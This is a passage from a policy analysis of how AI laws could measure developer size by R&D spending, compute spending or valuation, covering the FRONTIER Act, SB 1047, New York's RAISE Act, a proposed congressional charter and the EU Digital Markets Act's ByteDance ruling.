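The bill also does not clearly give anyone the power to decide how expenditures are counted. Its rulemaking section covers safety frameworks, licences for verification organisations, model changes, reporting procedures and increases in the thresholds, but does not mention this. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as narrow. A clause allowing the Commerce Department to prescribe an allocation method, and requiring each company to keep the same one from year to year,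 would fill the gap.

Many companies could avoid dividing their shared costs. If a company's direct AI costs already exceed the line, shared costs can't change the result. If its total spending on research, computing equipment and security is below the line, no division of shared costs can put it over. The group in the example above has $400 million of direct costs and $1.9 billion in total, so it would have to divide its shared costs. The largest technology companies would not need to, at least for the $1 billion line.

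### Evidence that companies relabel research

A company can also change its R&D total by reclassifying costs. The best evidence comes from China, where high-technology firms that qualify for the InnoCom programme pay 15% tax on profits instead of the standard 25% in place since 2008. To qualify, a firm must spend a minimum share of its sales on research: 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax records with about 1.2 million yearly observations of manufacturing firms from 2008 to 2011.

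The study tested for bunching, as the Spanish study of revenue did. Firms bunched sharply at 3%, 4% and 6%, and each size group bunched only at its own cutoff. Large foreign-owned firms, which had other tax breaks before 2008, showed no clear bunching until they lost those breaks. Among firms near the cutoffs in 2011, the programme raised reported research spending by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones.

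Some of that increase was other spending relabelled as research. Chinese accounts record research as a type of administrative expense, so the researchers checked the other administrative expenses and found that they dropped abruptly at the cutoff. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify. The researchers caution that the drop alone does not prove relabelling, because firms choose whether to join the programme and some may really have moved money into research. Using a full model of firms' decisions that allows for those choices, they estimate that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled.

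Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms manipulated their sales figures to qualify, and suggest that tax invoices held by customers and suppliers made this difficult. An invoice shows that a company paid a salary or bought a server, but not whether the employee or the machine was doing research. R&D spending is therefore easier to manipulate in this way than revenue, although Spanish firms did keep their revenue just below a threshold.

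Unlike the Chinese firms, which wanted to report more research, an AI developer near a threshold would want to report less. It could classify work on a model as maintenance, customer support or a cost of sales. ASC 730 leaves room for this because its definition of research and development excludes routine improvements and adaptations for particular customers. KPMG says that deciding whether retraining gives a model new abilities or only keeps it current takes judgement, often with help from the software team. The company's own engineers are thus best placed to classify the cost. A developer that spent $1.3 billion on research and moved a quarter of it to other headings would report $975 million.

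That is probably too pessimistic for frontier developers. The Chinese estimate covers a very large number of manufacturers, whereas a regulator could examine a handful of laboratories far more closely. The FRONTIER definition also prevents the easiest relabelling because it counts fine-tuning and modification as well as new models. The main relabelling still possible is to describe research computing as the cost of serving customers.

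Companies may also report no research figure. *Missing R&D* (Koh and Reeb, 2015) compared US firms that leave research spending blank in their accounts with firms that report it as zero. Of the firms that left it blank, 10.5% filed for and received patents, 14 times the rate among firms that reported zero. Those with patents also became more likely to report research after they were forced to change auditors, which suggests that some had been doing research without reporting it. Patents are an imperfect guide, since a firm can receive one for work it did years earlier.

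A regulator looking for companies to investigate should therefore not treat a missing R&D figure as zero. *Deleting Unreported Innovation* (Koh, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) similarly shows that dropping firms with no visible innovation, or treating them as having none, can bias a study's results. The leading AI laboratories are too well known to be missed this way, but a regulator could more easily miss a subsidiary of an industrial group or a private company that publishes little.

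### Safety work counts towards the line

The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation, so money spent to make models safer moves a developer closer to the heavier duties. Suppose a laboratory has spent $990 million over 36 months, has more than $50 million in revenue, and is considering a $15 million contract with outside experts to test whether its next model could help someone build a weapon. It could stay below the threshold by forgoing the tests. If it signed the contract, its spending would rise to $1.005 billion, and once the law was fully in effect, it would have 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor.

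The incentive to cut safety work is strongest for developers close to a line, and it would usually be brief. A fast-growing laboratory will cross $1 billion within months even if it cuts testing. A laboratory whose spending is growing slowly or has levelled off could stay near the line for years, and safety work may look easier to cut than training. Complying with the duties also adds to spending, because a large developer's framework must cover cybersecurity and outside assessment, and the cost of both counts towards the $10 billion line.

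Excluding all security and evaluation spending would create a worse problem, because a laboratory could describe part of its training as evaluation, and the Chinese evidence suggests that some would. Developers use many of the same graded tasks to measure a model and to train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its attempts. Pre-release evaluation would also count under a metric based on company accounts, because ASC 730 treats tests of alternative versions of a product as research.

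It would be better to exclude only the fees a developer pays independent organisations to test its models or audit its safety practices. The invoices are easy to check, and an outside tester has little reason to disguise a training run as testing. The bill already contains a suitable test of independence, because it bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other. Congress would have to write the exclusion into the definition, since the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not change what counts towards them.

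## Spending on computing power

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense, according to Hindustan Times, and a law could measure a developer's size by that expense alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a threshold for compute spending that could replace one for total research spending or be used alongside it. A compute threshold leaves out salaries and share options, so nobody has to value options or decide which engineers work on AI. But the law would still need a way to price chips that a developer owns, leases or gets free from an investor.

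### Operations, the cost of a run, and the yearly bill

People use "compute" for three different quantities. The first is the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, like the 10^26 operations in the state laws. The second is the cost of those steps in dollars. The third covers a whole company rather than one model, and is everything the company pays for computing in a year, including experiments, abandoned models and running models for customers.

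The same number of operations can cost very different amounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that ordinary pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, a share called utilisation, and that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They use the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip, about 10^15 operations per second. In the middle of both ranges, 10^26 operations take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $253 million. The cost is about $120 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, and about $562 million at 15% and $3.00.

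Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so the same number of operations costs more. Lower-precision arithmetic reduces the cost. An H800 runs about 50% faster at lower precision, and at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, the 10^26 operations would cost about $79 million.

### How each kind of supply becomes a yearly cost

Rented cloud computing is the simplest to count, because the cost is the number of chip-hours times the agreed price. Large customers negotiate discounts, and they often reserve chips for years, which means paying for hours when the chips sit idle. The invoice total includes both the discounts and the idle hours, so it is a better figure than an estimate from list prices.

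Owned chips have no yearly price, so an accountant has to construct one:

Yearly cost = chips and networking ÷ their useful life + buildings and power equipment ÷ their useful life + running costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If costs scale in proportion to capacity, a ten-megawatt site costs $380 million to build and $9 million a year to run. If $260 million of the construction cost goes on chips and networking that last five years, and $120 million on buildings and power equipment that last fifteen, the site costs $69 million a year. That total includes $52 million for chips and networking, $8 million for buildings and power equipment, and $9 million for running the site.

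If each chip and its share of the cooling draw two kilowatts, the site holds 5,000 chips, which provide 43.8 million chip-hours a year. Renting that many chip-hours would cost $66 million to $131 million at Denain and Wu's prices. Those prices are assumptions for an older chip than a new site would hold, so the true rent is probably higher.

| How the law counts the same 5,000 chips | Year of purchase | Each later year |
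|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | $389 million | $9 million |
| Depreciation and running costs | $69 million | $69 million |
| Rent for the same capacity | $66 million to $131 million | $66 million to $131 million |

If the threshold is $100 million a year and the law counts cash spending, the developer exceeds it in the first year and falls far below it afterwards. If the law counts depreciation, the developer is always below it. A developer that rents the same chips could be above or below it. Rent is usually higher than depreciation, partly because the chips' owner wants a return on its investment. If the buyer borrowed the $380 million at 8%, its first-year interest would be about $30 million, bringing its total cost to about $99 million.

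Depreciation gives the steadiest figure, but that figure depends on how long the company expects its chips to last. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning such a data centre, so the expected lifespan matters more than any other assumption. If the example company wrote off its chips and networking over three years instead of five, its yearly cost would rise from $69 million to $104 million.

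#### Credits from investors

A cloud company can pay for a stake in a developer with credits, which the developer exchanges for computing. A developer might, for example, receive credits worth $300 million at list prices in return for shares. Because it pays no cash, it could report zero under a law that counts money spent. Its accounts would normally record an expense as it uses the credits, but at their fair value, which might be $180 million if large customers usually pay 40% less than list price. The developer could therefore defend reporting zero, $180 million or $300 million for the same computing. A statute should say that credits count and specify the price at which they count.

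#### Leased capacity and joint ventures

Frontier developers commonly lease equipment. Anthropic has five-year leases for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. US accounting rules treat some leases like rent and others like a purchase with a loan. A developer that pays $100 million at the end of each year for five years would report a yearly cost of $100 million if the lease counts as rent. If it counts as a purchase, at 8% interest, the developer would record an asset of about $399 million and write off about $80 million a year. It would report interest separately, about $32 million in the first year, and could argue that this is a financing cost, not a computing cost.

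Sometimes a joint venture or a special-purpose company (one that exists only to hold particular assets and debts) buys the chips and leases them to the developer. The developer's own spending is then the lease payments, unless accounting rules require the developer to include the other company's assets in its accounts. Developers could use such companies to stay below a spending threshold.

A measure that includes chip purchases can also count the same chips for two companies. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A law that counted purchases for the owner and rent for the tenant would include those chips in the figures for both SpaceX and its tenants. It would be more accurate to count capacity only for the company that uses it, subtracting whatever the owner rents out.

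### Two laws that priced a training run

The final version of SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if those operations cost over $100 million. The developer would have assessed that cost itself, "using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The bill would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

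An earlier version had a performance clause instead of a dollar test. The clause extended coverage to models with less training that were likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained above 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how statutes can identify the most advanced models, points out that this clause brought more models under coverage, whereas the dollar test that replaced it could only remove them.

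At first the dollar threshold would have excluded nobody, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at 2024 prices. But the price of computing tends to fall, so models trained with well over 10^26 operations might later cost less than the threshold, according to the paper. The $79 million example above is such a case. According to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but not the dollar threshold, which was adjusted only for inflation.

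The first version of New York's RAISE Act used a similar cost test. According to *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed with legislative leaders to replace the test with a revenue threshold when she signed that version on 19 December 2025. The cost test therefore never applied to anyone, but its wording shows how hard such a test is to draft.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent a total of more than $100 million in compute costs on training frontier models. "Compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run, at average published US cloud prices when training began. A frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A cheaper model also qualified if its developer had spent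 more than $5 million distilling it, meaning training it on the outputs of a frontier model.

The $100 million total added almost nothing to these definitions. Any company that had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent $100 million on that model, so the total mattered only for companies that distilled other developers' models. A company spending $6 million on each distilled model would have needed to make seventeen to qualify. The total had no time limit, so a developer that crossed it would have stayed over it permanently, even if it stopped training.

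Opinions differed on whether the test was workable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supported the bill and called the cost definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". A reader replied that a run costing $99 million would fall outside the definition however many operations it used, and that cheaper hardware would make the definition easier to avoid.

Critics of compute-based tests more often object to the operation count on which the cost is based. Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about failed runs and synthetic data apply equally to a dollar figure, because pricing a run requires deciding what to include in it. They also ask how to treat a model that keeps learning after release, which makes training and use hard to separate. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, expects New York's attorney general to face such questions under the amended law's 10^26-operation test.

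New York's definition left unclear how to price compute. It began with the cost "incurred to pay for compute", but a developer using its own chips does not pay anyone for a training run. It also did not specify which chip to price, or whether to use the on-demand hourly price or the price under a three-year reservation. A developer could reasonably pick any figure in Denain and Wu's range, so the cost of the same 10^26 operations could be anywhere from $120 million to $562 million.

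None of this seems to have prompted the change, which Loring attributes to Hochul's wish for a common benchmark with California. The two definitions, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) sets side by side, would have covered different companies. For example, a laboratory with a $150 million training run and no sales would have counted as large in New York but not in California.

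### Most of the bill is outside the final run

New York's original definition counted only the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate how much of a developer's research computing this leaves out. They took research computing costs for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from the documents for their stock-market listings, and estimated the cost of the final runs from the operations used to train each released model. They compared the final-run costs with the research computing costs, and included an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI alongside.

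OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about 10% of it on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12% of it on final runs, and MiniMax spent $141 million, 23% of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. At OpenAI's ratio, a developer would have to spend about $1 billion on research computing before its final runs reached $100 million.

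The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. The Z.ai figure covers fees to outside computing providers, so it omits any research done on the company's own chips.

A developer also pays to run finished models for customers. Epoch AI cites press reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training models, $1.8 billion on serving them and $1 billion on research computing, with the research cost spread over several years. This spreading is probably why the same research and training budget comes to $4 billion here, a fifth less than the $5 billion above.

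Anthropic's filing, analysed by Tom's Hardware, gives more recent numbers. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Of the 2026 figure, $2.38 billion went on serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Outsiders cannot reproduce this breakdown, because Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost.

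### Which activities count towards a model

The main rule in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is to count all the computing and technical costs of developing a model, including work that left no direct trace in the final version. The count excludes human labour and hardware purchases. *Measuring Training Compute*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends a narrower count. Its rules are for counting computing operations, but they carry over easily to costs.

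| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | RAISE Act as first signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions trained and then discarded | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Count | Leave out | Probably count, as chip time in the final run |
| Generating synthetic training data | Count | No rule | Leave out |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Count | No rule | Leave out, but a lower line for distilled models |
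| Work done only to reduce risks to society | Leave out, with a written justification | No exemption | No exemption |

The largest disagreement is over whether to count the computing power used on discarded versions of a model. The Frontier Model Forum argues that it should not count, because information from a discarded version does not enter the final model. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the failed versions are part of how they found the successful one. Their argument is stronger for a law about danger, since the whole search produced the capable model. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that excluding discarded versions would ignore most of what developers spend.

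Distillation creates a similar gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues point out that V3 learned partly from a more powerful DeepSeek model, R1, whose training cost was not in that figure. They would count such a teacher model if the developer trained or paid for it. They exempt models and data that others have released openly, because the original costs are hard to find and anyone can use them. To prevent abuse of the exemption, they suggest counting anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before the project began.

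Heim and Koessler simplify the count further than the Frontier Model Forum does. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they recommend measuring only the large pre-training run, so that developers need not measure again after every round of fine-tuning. That was reasonable when pre-training used nearly all the computing power, but it is less so now that reinforcement learning uses a growing share. Epoch AI argues that the combined total for pre-training and reinforcement learning also becomes a worse guide to ability if later training adds more ability per operation.

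Casper and colleagues would set separate thresholds for cost and operations, and cover any developer that exceeds either one. They use training data to show how a developer could stay below a single threshold. It could avoid a cost threshold by using machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computing, or avoid an operations threshold by using data written by people, which is expensive but takes no computing. They would also require an itemised report justifying every estimate and exemption, which an auditor could check.

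### A simpler count for the whole company

Measuring a company's total yearly spending on computing power avoids most of these disputes. A discarded version, a teacher model and a batch of synthetic data all use chips that the company paid for in the same year, so nobody has to decide which model each belongs to. Casper and colleagues treat basic research that serves several models as a grey area, but a yearly total counts it once.

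A law would still have to separate spending on development from spending on serving, unless it counted all spending on computing power. Counting everything would leave a developer nothing to gain from describing research as customer service. The main drawback is that a company with a popular but unremarkable product might exceed the threshold through serving costs, though a 10^26-operation test for models would exclude most such companies. Risk could also justify including serving, because models like o1 gain ability from computing done after training.

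Even when a law counts the whole bill, developers can pay different prices for the same computing power. A law can correct for this by applying SB 1047's market-price approach to the whole company. The regulator would publish an hourly rate for each main type of chip every year. A developer would multiply that rate by the hours each chip was available to it, whether it rented, owned or leased the chips or paid with credits. The 5,000 chips in the earlier example would then count for the same amount in every case.

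Setting the rates would take judgement. Anthropic uses Nvidia and AMD chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Google largely control the rental price of their own designs. Rates would also fall as chips age. Still, officials would make those choices once for all developers, instead of each developer choosing its own depreciation schedule.

The law would also have to count the computing a developer has received, not what it has ordered. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's outstanding orders at roughly $800 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrives at about the same total. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so orders show early which developers will cross a spending threshold. Orders are also useful for applying Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause on planned spending, because a signed contract is much better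 evidence than an internal forecast.

### What outsiders can confirm

Compute leaves more evidence outside the company than any other kind of research spending. A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours each customer bought, when, and at what price. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* published figures for OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's Azure cloud, based on leaked documents. Both companies declined to comment, so the figures are unconfirmed, but a regulator could request records of this kind. A provider's records do not reliably show what the customer was computing, so they are better evidence of the total bill than of the split between training and serving.

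Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, suggest that cloud providers could be required to identify customers who buy very large amounts of computing and ask how they plan to use it. They also warn that a developer could spread its work over several clouds so that each provider sees only a medium-sized customer, much as some bank customers split large payments because banks must report transactions above $10,000. Adding up the providers' reports would reveal this, provided that every large provider has to file one and each developer appears under a single name.

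Chip sellers can confirm purchases. An invoice from Nvidia shows how many chips a company bought and what it paid, enough to check the starting point for depreciation. But the buyer may be a company that rents computing power to the developer, such as SpaceX, or a special-purpose company that the regulator doesn't recognise. Chips that a cloud company designs for its own data centres may never be sold.

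Power data gives a rough check on reported spending that does not depend on contracts. At two kilowatts per chip, a site that draws 100 megawatts all year is running about 50,000 chips, which would rent for $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion a year at Denain and Wu's prices. A developer that reports spending $200 million on such a site would need to explain the difference. But electricity data doesn't identify who rents the chips, and a 50% error in the assumed power per chip changes the estimate by about as much.

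These checks are better at verifying a declared figure than at finding hidden computing. A European Commission publication, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, treats verifying declared and undeclared training runs as separate problems. For a declared bill, the regulator can ask the named suppliers for matching records. To find undeclared computing, it needs records from suppliers the developer has not named, which only a general reporting duty would provide.

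Some suppliers own part of the developers they sell to. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. An investor whose stake could lose value if the developer came under heavier duties has a reason to describe discounts and credits in whatever way lowers the developer's reported spending. A regulator should ask such suppliers for chip-hours and apply its own rates, because a supplier can choose how to describe a price but would have to falsify its records to change the hours.

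## Valuation

A company's valuation is the price of the whole company, calculated from what investors pay for a part of it. An AI developer can be worth billions of dollars before it has sold anything or spent much on chips. The European Union uses valuation as a size metric in its law on large online platforms, and a member of the US House wants to use it to decide which AI companies need permission from Congress to operate.

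### How a company gets its value

A listed company's value is its market capitalisation, which is the share price times the number of shares. A company with 400 million shares trading at $50 has a market capitalisation of $20 billion. Anyone can calculate this on any trading day. A law only has to specify a date, or a period to average over, and whether to count shares that employees could still buy under options.

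A private company has no daily share price, but it sells new shares to investors from time to time in funding rounds. Its valuation is usually the price per share in the latest round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. News reports on a start-up's value nearly always give this figure, called the headline valuation.

A third figure comes from appraisals done for tax purposes. Employees of a US company can owe extra tax if it grants them options to buy shares at less than market value, so private companies pay for an appraisal before they set the option price. Under section 409A of the tax code, the Internal Revenue Service normally has to accept an independent appraisal for twelve months, unless it is grossly unreasonable or something important changes. The appraiser estimates the company's value, divides it among the classes of shares according to their rights,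 and applies a discount because private shares are hard to sell. The result is a price for common shares, the kind employees get. Companies prefer a low price because employees then pay less for their shares.

### One company, several values

Investors in private technology companies usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that common shares lack. The most common is the right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything if the company is sold. The headline valuation prices every share as if it had the same rights.

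Suppose a laboratory has 97.5 million common shares and sells 2.5 million preferred shares at $20 each, raising $50 million. At that price, its 100 million shares give it a headline valuation of $2 billion, although the investors bought only 2.5% of the company. Suppose also that everyone expects one of three outcomes. The example ignores interest, and the outcome figures are in millions of dollars.

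| Outcome | Chance | Price a buyer pays for the company | Preferred holders receive | Common holders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 25% | 4,000 | 100 | 3,900 |
| Modest sale | 50% | 400 | 50 | 350 |
| Failure | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **1,200** | **50** | **1,150** |

The investors paid a fair price, because their shares are worth $50 million on average. But the company is worth $1.2 billion, not $2 billion, and a common share is worth about $11.80, not $20. Most of the difference comes from the modest sale, in which the preferred holders get all their money back but would get only $10 million from a 2.5% stake without that right.

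The terms of the deal can change the headline valuation substantially even when the company stays the same. If the investors bought common shares with their $50 million, they would want about 4.2% of the company, for a headline valuation of $1.2 billion. If the laboratory promised them 1.2 times their money back, they would accept 2%, for a headline valuation of $2.5 billion. A tax appraiser who applied a 25% discount to the common shares would value them at about $8.85 each, or $885 million for all 100 million shares. A law with a $1 billion threshold would therefore cover this laboratory based on its headline valuation but not its tax appraisal.

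The gap is large in practice too. *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) valued 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, using a model that accounts for the terms of each share class. The terms came from legal filings. Headline valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were more than 100% above it. Common shares, which have none of the protections, were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

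Some investors had stronger rights than in the example. In 15% of the unicorns, recent investors had a guaranteed return if the company listed its shares, and in 24% they could block a listing at a low price. In 30%, they ranked ahead of all other investors. The 48% average gap is a model's estimate for companies that raised money before the current AI boom, so it may not fit today's laboratories. Headline valuations should still exceed fair value wherever new investors get better rights than everyone else. At the average gap, a company with a fair value of $700 million would have a headline valuation of just over $1 billion.

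### A charter from Congress above $1 billion

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released the framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. It would require AI companies valued at $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies valued below $1 billion would apply to a new federal body, the National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need fresh approval after ten years.

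Valuation therefore serves a different purpose here than revenue does in SB 53. Every AI company would need a charter and have to meet its conditions, which include independent safety officers and federal approval of high-risk systems before release. The $1 billion threshold only determines whether an agency or Congress grants the charter. That still matters a great deal, because an agency can work through a queue of applications, while a company that needs a charter from Congress depends on members finding time to vote on it and agreeing.

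The proposal is a framework, not yet a bill, although Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls it one. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) still described it as a framework in early December. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company". That gap is more serious with a valuation test than with a test of AI spending, because thousands of companies worth over $1 billion use AI somewhere in their business. If the definition is broad, Congress could have to vote on charters for retailers and drug makers. A bill would also have to say which valuation counts. The laboratory in the example would go to Congress if the bill used its $2 billion headline valuation, and to the new authority if it used its $885 million appraisal.

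It is also unclear whether a company with a charter from the authority should keep it until the ten years are up if the company grows past $1 billion, or should need a vote in Congress within months of a successful funding round. The second rule would give a company near the line a strong reason to avoid such a round.

### The €75 billion test in Europe

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose online platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. The Act deals with competition rather than safety, but it is in force and a court has examined its valuation test.

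The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company has a significant impact on the EU market if it offers the same platform service in at least three member states and meets one of two financial tests. It must have either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market capitalisation, or equivalent fair market value, of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. The platform must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. If it has met those user thresholds in each of the last three years, the act presumes that its position is entrenched. A company that meets all the tests can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper, but must show this with a high degree of plausibility.

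According to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, was the only gatekeeper to miss the turnover test and qualify on its value instead. ByteDance sued the European Commission over the designation, and the EU General Court rejected the challenge in *Judgment of the General Court* (2024).

ByteDance's main argument about value was that most of it came from business in China and so didn't reflect the company's impact in Europe. TikTok's EU revenue was less than 5% of the group's total. The court replied that the test applies to the whole company's worldwide value, wherever that value comes from. ByteDance could use wealth made in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe. If cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, ByteDance had to prove it, and the court thought such barriers were hard to reconcile with TikTok's growth to 125 million EU users by 2022.

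The court also explained why the act has two financial tests. High turnover shows that a company already earns money from its European users. A high value, combined with many users, suggests that it could do so in the near future. TikTok had launched in the EU only in 2018 and was still spending to attract users and advertisers, so its low revenue was weak evidence that it lacked that potential.

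The court agreed with ByteDance that the Commission made an error of law by dismissing the company's low EU turnover as irrelevant. A company may use low turnover, together with other evidence, to show that its value exaggerates its position in Europe. Low turnover alone can't be enough, because a company would then have to meet both financial tests when the act requires only one. ByteDance's other arguments failed, so the error did not change the result.

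In its pending appeal to the EU's highest court, ByteDance argues that the judgment ignored the need for a link between a company's market value and what it could earn from EU users, according to EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 26 September 2024 by Bytedance Ltd* (2024). At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyers said the law was catching fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched giants, and the Commission answered that TikTok's rapid growth was the reason to act early, Courthouse News reported. In October the court's adviser, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. Biondi's opinion is weaker evidence of how they will rule on market value, because the court asked him about only some of ByteDance's arguments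 and not that one, as Schrepel (2026) notes in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*.

The case does not resolve the hardest practical problem, which is how to calculate the "fair market value" of a private company. ByteDance accepted that its value was above €75 billion, so the court never had to decide this, but a laboratory near a threshold would dispute the calculation.

Only part of the court's reasoning applies to AI safety. How much a company could earn from European users has little to do with whether its models are dangerous. But the Commission also defended the value test as a measure of financial capacity, meaning access to financial markets and the ability to buy other innovative companies. The court accepted that ByteDance's value reflected such capacity. An AI developer can use the same capacity to buy chips and hire researchers.

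### Finding a laboratory before it spends

Suppose some well-known researchers start a laboratory and sell a fifth of it for $1 billion. The laboratory then has a headline valuation of $5 billion, no revenue and almost no spending. A valuation test would cover it immediately. A revenue test might not cover it for years, and the FRONTIER Act's spending test would not cover it until it had spent most of the money.

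This is the best argument for valuation, but a model test removes much of valuation's advantage. Under California's definition, the laboratory is not a frontier developer until it begins to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That run would cost about $250 million in the middle of Denain and Wu's price ranges, and most research computing is used for experiments rather than final training runs. By then a spending test would be close to covering the laboratory too, particularly one that counts planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's does.

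A law could also count the money a laboratory has raised. A $1 billion investment appears in bank records and is the same amount whether the investors got a fifth of the company or a tenth. Money raised seems a better measure than valuation for spotting a rich laboratory early, although it would miss one that funds its research from a founder's fortune or a parent company's profits.

Valuation is also unstable. A listed developer worth $1.3 billion could fall to $910 million in a bad month for technology shares, without any change in its models or staff. Averaging over a year, as the Digital Markets Act does, smooths out most of this. Private companies have the opposite problem, because their headline valuation doesn't change between funding rounds. If a laboratory last sold shares at a valuation of $800 million, that remains its headline valuation until it sells more, even if its newest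 model has made it worth $5 billion.

Investors are also paying for everything else they expect the company to do, which may include selling medicines or designing chips. Separating the part of a valuation that comes from AI would be even harder than separating AI revenue, because no invoices record what investors expect from each line of business. An AI division inside a larger group has no share price of its own, and a non-profit laboratory has no shares. Market capitalisation also measures only the owners' stake, so a developer that borrows $2 billion to buy chips gains a great deal of computing power without becoming any more valuable on this metric.

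Market capitalisation is the easiest metric to verify, and a private valuation is among the hardest. A US start-up must file a charter with the state where it is incorporated, and the charter usually gives the issue price and rights of each class of preferred share. A regulator could use the charter and the company's list of shareholders to reconstruct a headline valuation. But calculating a fair value requires a model like Gornall and Strebulaev's, and the company's experts would contest its assumptions.

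### Delaying or lowering the price

A private company can raise money without setting a share price by selling convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at the next round, or similar contracts called SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity). A laboratory whose last round valued it at $800 million could raise $300 million this way, and its headline valuation would still be $800 million. These contracts often include a cap, the highest valuation at which the money will convert into shares. A $3 billion cap would be fair evidence that the investors thought the laboratory could be worth about that much, and a statute could count the cap. Loans secured by chips and advance payments from customers also postpone a priced round, but they have no cap.

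Lowering the price of a funding round costs more. A founder who raises $500 million at a post-money valuation of $950 million gives up about 53% of the company, compared with 25% at $2 billion. Few would do that to avoid paperwork. Changing the terms is cheaper. The example laboratory sold common shares and cut its headline valuation from $2 billion to $1.2 billion at no real cost to anyone. An investor that is also a business partner, often a cloud company, could pay less for its shares and more for a licence, and both contracts would look normal.

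There is evidence from US securities rules that companies hold down their market value to stay below a regulatory threshold. From 2004, a listed company whose public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) reached $75 million had to pay an outside auditor to report on its internal financial controls. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies below the threshold invested less than comparable firms, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. These companies also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found that companies bunched below several public-float thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012, and used the extent of the bunching to estimate that disclosure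 and governance rules cost the median US listed company 4.1% of its market capitalisation.

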